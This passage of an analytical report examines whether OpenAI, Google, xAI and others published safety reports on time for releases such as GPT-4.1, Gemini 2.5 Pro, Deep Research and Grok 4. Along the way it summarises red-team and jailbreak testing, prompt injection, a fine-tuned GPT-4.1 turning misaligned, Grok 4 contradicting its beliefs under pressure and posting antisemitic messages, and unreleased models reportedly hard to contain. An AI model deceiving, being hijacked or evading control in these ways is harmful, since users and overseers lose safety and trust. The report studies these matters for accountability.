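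Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI justified not calling GPT-4.1 a frontier model by saying that o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI released those two models, with a system card, on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. If a company could count its own unreleased models as part of the frontier, it could exclude almost any release by keeping a stronger model unreleased. The timing made little difference in this case, because o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already public.

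### The new Preparedness Framework

The spokesperson's other document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the company's policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI revised it on 15 April, the day after releasing GPT-4.1. The framework includes a promise to publish, which has its own scope qualifiers.

Under the heading "Public disclosures", OpenAI says it will release information about its Preparedness Framework results "for major deployments". This should include the scope of testing, the results for each category of dangerous capability it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. If a model has passed OpenAI's High threshold, the company will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property.

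OpenAI doesn't define "major," so the word has the same weakness as "significant" in the White House pledge. The clause also has no deadline. OpenAI promises to publish the results of a particular process, so it has nothing to publish for a model that never goes through that process. The promise therefore applies only to releases that are both major and covered by the framework.

A release is covered if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in an earlier report on safeguards. The thresholds are high because the framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's examples of covered releases include "every frontier model" it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3. It doesn't define "frontier" here either,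 though the examples suggest more than one model can qualify at a time.

Another example, more relevant to GPT-4.1, is incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), which the framework covers if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". GPT-4.1 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a large increase, but outsiders can't know whether OpenAI expected it. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures. In the same document, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so this exemption could have applied very widely in April 2025.

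In doubtful cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model. This at least identifies who decides, which the government pledges don't do. But the group is a committee of OpenAI leaders judging their own company's releases, and the framework doesn't require them to publish a finding that a model isn't covered.

Under the framework, OpenAI also commits to reporting less than the White House pledge requires. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. It no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. The publication clause doesn't require information on bias or on the tasks for which a model is unsuitable, so OpenAI could follow the framework and still break the pledge.

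Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, according to Obsolete. He objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, and that removing a commitment is better than keeping it and not following it. He complained that OpenAI should have been clearer about the change.

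### Can a model be risky without leading?

OpenAI's defence rests on the assumption that a model weaker than the frontier adds little risk, since anyone who wants to misuse AI can use a stronger one. The LessWrong post, which is critical of OpenAI, largely accepts this for GPT-4.1 and finds "very little marginal risk" in the release. But it argues that a cheaper or faster model can effectively create new risks by making harmful activities practical or profitable.

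The argument about cost applies better to GPT-4.1 mini than to GPT-4.1, although the smaller model has a much weaker claim to be at the frontier. A scam operation that generated ten million tokens of text a day would have paid $1,500 a day for GPT-4.5's output and $80 for GPT-4.1's, but GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive. At the $10 per million output tokens that Interconnects gives for GPT-4o's launch, the same text would have cost $100, so GPT-4.1 hardly changed what a scammer could afford. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 mini matched or exceeded GPT-4o on tests of intelligence while costing 83 percent less.

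The post also objects that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had applied its usual safeguards to GPT-4.1 or whether they worked. The post assumes OpenAI had applied them, but asks for at least a sentence confirming it. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o, though not enough to prevent its release. GPT-4.1 was more capable, they argue, so its dangerous capabilities might have crossed a threshold that GPT-4o's had not. OpenAI may well have checked this internally, but it didn't publish an answer.

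### What later tests found

On 14 May, a month after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI published some safety results for it in the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a new web page comparing OpenAI's models on four kinds of test. At about the same time, it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that paying subscribers could select the model and that GPT-4.1 mini was replacing GPT-4o mini as the default, including for free users. Even if the API launch had left doubt about whether GPT-4.1 had been given a significant public release, that was hard to argue after the ChatGPT launch.

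The GPT-4.1 scores below come from the hub, as reported by VentureBeat. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scores come from the February system card. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers, standard requests | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers, harder requests | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
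| Resisting jailbreaks from academic research (StrongReject) | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Following the developer's system instructions when a user contradicts them | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on facts about people (PersonQA) | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as GPT-4o or better on most of these tests. The exception is StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, techniques for getting around its safety training. OpenAI scores each model only against the most effective tenth of these techniques for each prompt, so low scores are normal, but GPT-4.1's 0.23 is well below GPT-4o's 0.37.

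The comparison is approximate, because OpenAI updates both its models and its tests. eWeek reported that the highest PersonQA accuracy on the hub was 0.70, but GPT-4.5 had scored 0.78 in the February card. Either OpenAI left GPT-4.5 out of that part of the hub or the model's score had changed.

The hub falls short of a system card. OpenAI describes it as a snapshot of a subset of its tests, to be read alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Its four categories are disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions. They don't include bias or dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, both of which the White House pledge mentions. If the hub did count as a safety report, GPT-4.1's reporting lag would be 30 days.

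SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published the most detailed outside test of GPT-4.1, *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), eight days after the model's release. Its researchers built a chatbot that gave financial advice and instructed it to stay on topic, protect secrets and resist manipulation. They planted a fake administrator login and payment token in the instructions, then ran more than 1,000 attacks in 11 categories against the chatbot, once using GPT-4o and once using GPT-4.1.

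SplxAI concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Its figures for the whole test are less consistent. With the instructions unchanged, it reports more than twice as many failures as for GPT-4o in its summary, but three times as many in the body of the report. Editing the instructions to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model didn't help, but rewriting them from scratch greatly improved the results. One of the researchers told CyberScoop that the rewrite took four to five hours.

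These results suggest that much of the problem came from using old instructions with a new model. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than GPT-4o, so a developer has to spell out more of what it must not do. OpenAI's announcement recommended "being explicit and specific in prompts", but it didn't present this as a security issue. A business that kept its old instructions when it switched models could have made its chatbot less secure without noticing, and a safety report would have been an obvious place to warn about this. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, though, and it keeps its full list of attacks private, so others can't repeat the test exactly.

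A group led by the AI researcher Owain Evans fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws and then looked at its answers on other subjects. AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, including on gender roles, more often than GPT-4o did. This shows how GPT-4.1 responds to bad training data, which matters to developers who customise it, but it doesn't show that the ordinary model was misaligned.

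Later in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems including deceptive behaviour and weak resistance to jailbreaks. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4.1 as one of the four OpenAI models tested, along with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. The companies evidently thought GPT-4.1 was worth testing alongside models that, unlike it, had system cards.

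### The GPT-5 card

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also covered the small models, including two mini versions and a nano version for developers. OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the April release, as the predecessor of the new nano model, but GPT-4.1 nano had no system card.

The new nano model was far from the frontier. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 11 percent correctly without access to the web, compared with 55 percent for the main GPT-5 reasoning model. OpenAI concentrated on the two main models and put most evaluations of the others in an appendix. OpenAI didn't repeat the safety tests for GPT-5 Pro, which runs the main reasoning model with more computing power, because it considered the existing results a good enough guide.

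A company can therefore report on a minor model without writing a full card for it. OpenAI has since used other formats too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a single model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI could have covered GPT-4.1 in a similar addendum to GPT-4o's card in April 2025 without conceding that GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

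## Deciding whether public access is a "release": Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research

Google said it hadn't published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental". None of the pledges contains that word, so the argument was about whether an experimental release counts as a public release. Google could hardly have defended the missing report the way OpenAI defended GPT-4.1, because it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model available. On 25 March 2025, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

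### Was Gemini 2.5 Pro within scope?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably within the scope of the July 2023 pledge even under the moving reading, which sets the highest threshold. The percentages below come from the version of Google's model card dated 9 May. All three rivals were available when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
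| Expert questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 18.8 | 8.9 | No score | 8.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.0 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7 | 49.5 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4 | No score | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| Editing code (Aider polyglot, diff format) | 68.6 | 64.9 | No score | 56.9 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.8 | 70.3 | No score | 49.2 |

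Gemini led on four of the six tests. On the five tests with a score for Claude, Gemini averaged 64.4 and Claude 54.4, and Claude comes out ahead only if SWE-bench gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Google took its rivals' scores from their own reports and from public leaderboards, so small differences mean little. But it is far easier to choose weights that put Gemini first than it was for GPT-4.1.

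Kavukcuoglu had credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with "a new level of performance" and a much improved base model. That would have weakened any argument from Google that the model wasn't new, even though its card describes it as the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the model "clearly in scope" within days of its release, and Google's public defence didn't depend on denying this.

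### From first access to full report

| Date in 2025 | Day | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Opened the model to the public through AI Studio, its website for developers, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app |
| 29 March | 4 | Opened it to all users of the Gemini app |
| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
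| 3 April | 9 | Told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Added detailed results on dangerous capabilities |
| June | | Made the model generally available and published a longer technical report |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was free to use from the first day, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. At first, non-paying users had to use AI Studio. Four days later, Google opened the app version to everyone and posted on X that it wanted its most intelligent model in more people's hands "asap", according to Android Authority's *Google is now letting free users try out Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025).

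Kahn and Nolan counted six pages in the first card, but TIME reported eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. TIME said the 28 April update was 17 pages long.

General availability came last. When Google announced an upgraded preview, it said the preview would become the stable, generally available version in a couple of weeks. By then the public had been using some version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than two months.

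### The case for an "experimental" release

According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental rollout is meant to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. She said Google would publish a model card at that launch and had already run safety tests. Two weeks later, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

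This argument has some merit, because users find problems that a company's own testers miss, and a company may not want to write a report on a version it expects to replace within weeks. Google did replace this version in early May, but it handled the change by just updating the card. It could have published a card on 25 March and updated it in the same way.

It is also hard to call the rollout limited. TIME reported that hundreds of millions of free users received the model. Google's monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we announced in March*, lists the experimental model as available "to all Gemini users". Google may have limited how much each person could use it, but that doesn't make the release less public.

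A footnote in the 9 May card weakens the argument further. Google explains that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore described the model that people had already been using for 22 days, so Google apparently didn't need to change the model before reporting on it.

So Google owed a report on the March release under the White House pledge. It is less certain that taking 22 days broke the pledge, because the companies never agreed to a deadline. The "experimental" label matters even less for the Seoul reporting promise, which doesn't mention releases.

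### Had Google finished its tests?

Transformer argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had run any safety evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models.

Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that its pre-release testing included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". This may have sounded broader than it was, because the reply they quoted didn't mention Google's main tests for dangerous capabilities, which the company describes separately under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the model card, Google describes development evaluations as tests it runs throughout and after training. Those it reported measure things like how often the model breaks content rules, such as those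 on hate speech. People outside the model's development team conduct the assurance evaluations.

The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. It also sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. Google therefore tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, but not necessarily before every release. Google says in the card that its Gemini 2.0 results had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

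Google could therefore have followed its own policy and still released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing these tests. Kevin Bankston, the AI governance adviser, wrote on X that the late model card and the lack of red-teaming results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". He also considered that Google might have finished testing but now withheld its results until a model was available to all its users. Either would be a problem for a company that had promised to report, but only the first would mean that Google released the model without knowing how dangerous it was.

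Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, as Google had forecast from Gemini 2.0, but it did reach the alert threshold for one level concerned with help in cyberattacks. In tests where it attacked computer systems by itself, it solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded with a plan to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. TIME reported that the 28 April update was the first to give details of specific evaluations, including the improvement in hacking. Those details would have been useful in March to people who defend computer networks.

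### "Once per model family"

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". A family is a group of related models that share a number, such as Gemini 2.5, and can include large and small versions, later updates and variants for particular jobs. Because the report was due only after general availability, Google would publish its fullest account of a model after the period when the model changed most.

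The policy doesn't fit the White House pledge very well, because the companies promised reports on model releases, and one model family can include many releases. It also leaves a family without a full report if Google never makes it generally available.

Bankston was most concerned about fine-tuned versions, which a company trains further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. He thought Google might stop publishing separate results for them, even though a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original.

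Even ordinary updates can change a model noticeably. Between the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 70.4 to 75.6, but the score on AIME 2025 fell from 86.7 to 83.0. Google reported both versions in its updated card, along with new content-safety test results. For dangerous capabilities, however, it repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version and relied on the March results for the other three areas, including biological weapons.

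The shorter model cards fill part of the gap. When Google released Deep Think, a variant of Gemini 2.5, it published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. Google therefore didn't apply "once per model family" to all its safety reporting, though this card doesn't establish how it treats every fine-tuned version. Readers interested in a particular version can look for its model card first and use the family's technical report as a supplement.

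### Parliament and the government

In July 2025, a member of the British Parliament asked the technology department for its assessment of whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, but she didn't say whether Google had complied (Clark, 2025, *Google*). She added that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers, and she welcomed a new framework from Google on deception in AI models.

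During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had promised more than this, saying he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME. Reports in February 2025 suggested that the government had delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

Parliamentarians took the complaint directly to Google DeepMind's chief executive on 29 August in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories, but the campaign's page lists 63, perhaps because a few people signed late. Both outlets also dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place in May.

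The signatories rejected the "experimental" defence, arguing that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, to publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and to name each model's external testers and say when they test it.

The signatories had good reason to focus on deployment. In the first of the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". Google had to assess the risks by 25 March if deployment means public access, but had until June if it means general availability. Later laws include definitions meant to settle such questions, but the Seoul text has none.

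The campaigners' strongest point concerned outside involvement, because Google had been so reluctant to discuss it. The eighth Seoul commitment is to explain any part outsiders play in assessing risks, but Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British institute had tested the model. PauseAI found no mention of outside testing in the first card. The 28 April version mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI wrote that the later technical reports didn't name them either.

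After the letter, Google told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the AI Security Institute and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google had shared it with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings couldn't have influenced the decision to release it.

PauseAI accuses Google of breaking the spirit of the first commitment, because the first model card came almost a month after public access began and didn't mention outside testing. It calls Google's failure to say whether governments were involved an explicit breach of the eighth. The distinction is sensible, because the first commitment is about assessing risks, not publishing the results, and "as appropriate" leaves companies a lot of freedom. The second charge is slightly less clear than PauseAI suggests, since the eighth commitment has no deadline and might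 only require a general description of how a company works with outsiders. Even so, Google's five months without answering are hard to reconcile with its promise to explain.

### OpenAI's Deep Research

OpenAI had tried a similar defence in February 2025, with a different label. Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI launched it on 2 February for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and published no system card.

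The next day OpenAI added a note to its launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025). It said that it had tested the underlying model, rated it medium risk and run further tests on the dangers of web browsing. It called the launch a "limited release" and promised a system card when it widened access to ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper subscription. On 25 February it opened the tool to all Plus users and published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). TIME gives the reporting lag as 22 days, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by OpenAI's dates it was 23.

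The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked OpenAI about the missing card. In *We're in Deep Research*, he reported that OpenAI ran its safety tests before even a limited release, but believed it had to share the results only once it offered a model to Plus users, free users or developers using the API. A release to Pro subscribers alone didn't count. The White House pledge doesn't make this distinction.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had drawn the line in the wrong place, because anyone could pay $200 a month and anyone who wanted more than 100 queries a month could open several accounts. He quotes Miles Brundage, who agreed that companies can learn from releasing a product in stages but said this didn't mean "anything goes" at $200 a month.

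OpenAI still had a better case than Google. It opened Deep Research to a much smaller group, said in advance what event would lead to a report, and published the model's risk rating within a day. It also said it used the three weeks for more testing. Google released its model free to everyone and said little about its tests until critics complained.

But the Pro subscribers were members of the public, and they lacked information directly relevant to how they used the tool. A web page can contain hidden instructions that an AI model follows by mistake, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI reported in the card that its safeguards had stopped almost all such attacks in its own tests, but warned that some real attacks would be more advanced. The card also reported that one of OpenAI's outside testers had used Deep Research to find the communication channels of a group with a history of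 promoting violence, a finding relevant to people who might never use the tool.

The pledge also doesn't make clear whether putting an unreleased model inside a product counts as releasing it. When Deep Research launched, it ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI didn't release under its own name until 16 April. Subscribers were therefore using a form of o3 ten weeks before o3 had a system card.

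### Models for selected users

A release is public if ordinary people can get access by signing up or paying, and it isn't public if the company chooses each user. By this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Research were both public releases, regardless of Google's label or OpenAI's price. By late 2026, excluding releases of the second kind had become much more important.

On 28 October 2026, Google announced another model, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called the company's "next frontier model" and its strongest yet. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) reported that the model ranked first on an independent index of AI models while only selected cybersecurity experts could use it. Google offered it first to a group of cyber defenders and planned to add trusted partners gradually, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Everyone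 else would get access "as soon as possible". On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

So for 13 days, people outside Google were using perhaps the most capable model any company had announced, though it had not been publicly released. The White House pledge did not require a report during that time. If a company publishes a report on the day a model opens to everyone, its reporting lag is zero, however long selected customers have already been using the model.

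Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which describes the company's early-access scheme, gives a good reason for letting some users have a model early: a model that helps defenders find and fix software weaknesses could also help attackers exploit them. Governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies therefore get a head start. A detailed public report on the model's hacking abilities might reduce that advantage, and the White House pledge already lets companies leave out dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

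But this justifies withholding some results, not a whole report. Selected users need to know a model's limits as much as anyone does, and patients may depend on a hospital's computer systems without knowing which model the hospital uses. A company can send its partners private documentation, but outside researchers can't check it.

Google's reporting had become much fuller by then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a model it announced two weeks before Carbon, has sections on independent outside testing, work with other third parties and the Fairwind scheme. Readers might learn a good deal about Carbon from it too, since Park cites a description of Carbon as only a slightly improved Argon. But TrustList notes Google's claim that Carbon doubled Argon's success rate on an internal secure-coding test, and cybersecurity was the reason for restricting access.

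### Models that stay inside the company

A model that only a company's own staff can use is even further from a public release. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people at the companies wanted to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally.

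If a company did this, the White House commitment to publish reports would no longer apply to its strongest models. The pledge's drafters presumably thought people needed information about a model once they could use it, which was reasonable in 2023. But a model can harm people who have no access to it. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.

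The parliamentarians' definition of deployment wouldn't help here, because it too depends on public access. The Seoul reporting promise might help if read literally, but a critic would first have to find out that the model existed and how capable it was. With a public release, anyone can see when access began and test the model.

Mills describes one possible compromise, in which companies keep their most capable models to themselves but offer outsiders products for fields such as science and mathematics. OpenAI had already shown with Deep Research that a company can sell a product that runs on a model it hasn't released. A company could serve many customers this way without ever having to report on the model if "public release" refers only to the model itself. If the term also covers products that run on the model, the company would have to report once the first such product went on sale.

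## Measuring whether the reports were published, and when

Of 19 prominent releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI between May 2024 and November 2026, 12 had a safety report on the day people first got access. Another four got one 22 to 87 days later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, and on 23 November 2026 Google DeepMind's index of model cards had no entry for the company's two newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon.

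The dates below come from the companies' announcements and the reports. First access means public access, except for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI first gave to selected organisations.

| Release | First access | Safety report | Lag in days | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | A card covering all its abilities, including speech, would follow |
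| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 0 | |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 0 | |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 | |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | "Limited release" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | |
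| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | "Experimental" release |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | Undefined | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None known |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 | |
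| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November 2026 | None listed by 23 November | At least 13 | None known |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 18 November 2026 | None listed by 23 November | At least 5 | None known |

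The median lag is zero for the 16 releases with a report, and counting the other three as extremely late doesn't change it. The median can't rise above zero while more than half of the reports come out on launch day, however late the rest are. The share of releases with a same-day report is more informative, at 63 percent of all 19 releases or 75 percent of the 16 with a report. The median lag among the four delayed reports was 32.5 days.

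Some of the lags of zero are better supported than others. Willison (2025) linked to Gemini 3 Pro's model card in a post on launch day, so an outsider saw the card at the time. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, the launch dates are inferred from the dates on the cards, so their lags of zero are partly assumed.

The two missing cards from November 2026 are also uncertain. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model only five days before the date of the index, and Google may have been slow to update the index or may have published the cards elsewhere. But Google had last updated its entry for Argon on 13 October, before it announced Carbon or Neon, so it apparently hadn't extended Argon's card to cover them. If Google published both cards on launch day, the same-day share rises to 74 percent.

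### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream on 9 July 2025. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Elon Musk called the model "Ph.D. level in everything". Neither he nor his team mentioned during the demonstration that Grok had begun posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler" the day before. Willison (2025) complained that xAI expected developers to build on Grok 4 without even a model card. A week after the launch there was still no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported.

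xAI had not joined the White House commitments, so the word "significant" was no help to it or its critics. It had signed the Seoul commitments, and it could hardly deny that Grok 4 was a frontier model. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company claimed state-of-the-art results and wrote that its models "push the frontier of AI capabilities". The Seoul promise to report capabilities and limitations therefore applied, although it had no deadline.

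xAI marked that card "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which gives a lag of 42 days. The true figure could be smaller if xAI had posted an earlier version, or larger if it uploaded the document after the date printed on it.

The card contained results that people would have wanted in July. xAI was most concerned about biology. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the developer version of Grok 4 scored 60 percent and the consumer version 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. On a test of honesty under pressure, the developer version contradicted its own beliefs 43 percent of the time. xAI didn't test for help with radiological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall, partly because it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons and instructions to refuse dangerous requests.

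The delay also means that readers can't tell from the card how Grok 4 would have scored on launch day. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers" in August, with the safeguards then in place, and didn't say when it had added each one. A late report may therefore leave a permanent gap in the record of how a model behaved when it was new.

xAI was faster with its next major model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, but there is no reliable date for first access to that model, so it isn't in the table.

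### Which releases to count

Four of the 19 releases (Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) are in the table mainly because people complained about them. Without them, the same-day share would be 12 out of 15, or 80 percent. The rest are mostly well-known models, for which companies have the most reason to prepare a report in time. The table therefore can't show how often companies publish reports across all their releases.

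Adding less capable models could move the result either way. Anthropic wrote a full card for Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as not advancing the company's "capability frontier". OpenAI often updates an existing card instead. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, and its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates for several models in the GPT-6 series. A scorer who required a separate card for each model would mark these as missing, although OpenAI had published safety results for them.

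A company's own index of model cards is a poor source of releases to score, because it usually omits models without a card. Google's index, for example, mentions Gemini 2.0 Pro only in a footnote. Scoring only the models with entries would give Google a nearly perfect record. It is safer to start from product announcements and lists of the models developers can use, and then look for the reports.

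What counts as one release can also be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Counting them separately would credit Anthropic with two same-day reports when it published only one document.

### When the clock starts and stops

A single model can have several plausible launch dates. *Grok (xAI)*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists three for Grok 3: a presentation on 17 February 2025, a written announcement of the beta on 19 February and an API release on 3 April. If xAI had published a report on 3 April, the lag would have been 45 days, 43 days or zero, depending on which date counted as the launch.

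The choice of start date matters most for the disputed releases. If we count from the later launches that OpenAI and Google preferred for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither report was late and the same-day share rises from 63 to 74 percent. For Gemini 4 Carbon, counting from 28 October, when the first selected users got access, instead of from the public launch would double the minimum lag from 13 days to 26.

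OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-6 Astra. According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the company initially restricted the model to selected organisations. ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to companies' documents, has a copy of an OpenAI page that dates Astra's safety overview to 3 September, when deployment was beginning. Since OpenAI published the overview at the start of restricted access, people who got the model later could already read the overview.

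The end date can be misleading too. Google's index lists when each card was last updated, not when it was first published. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, which would give a lag of 94 days instead of 22. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March and revised the section on monitoring the model's reasoning seven weeks later.

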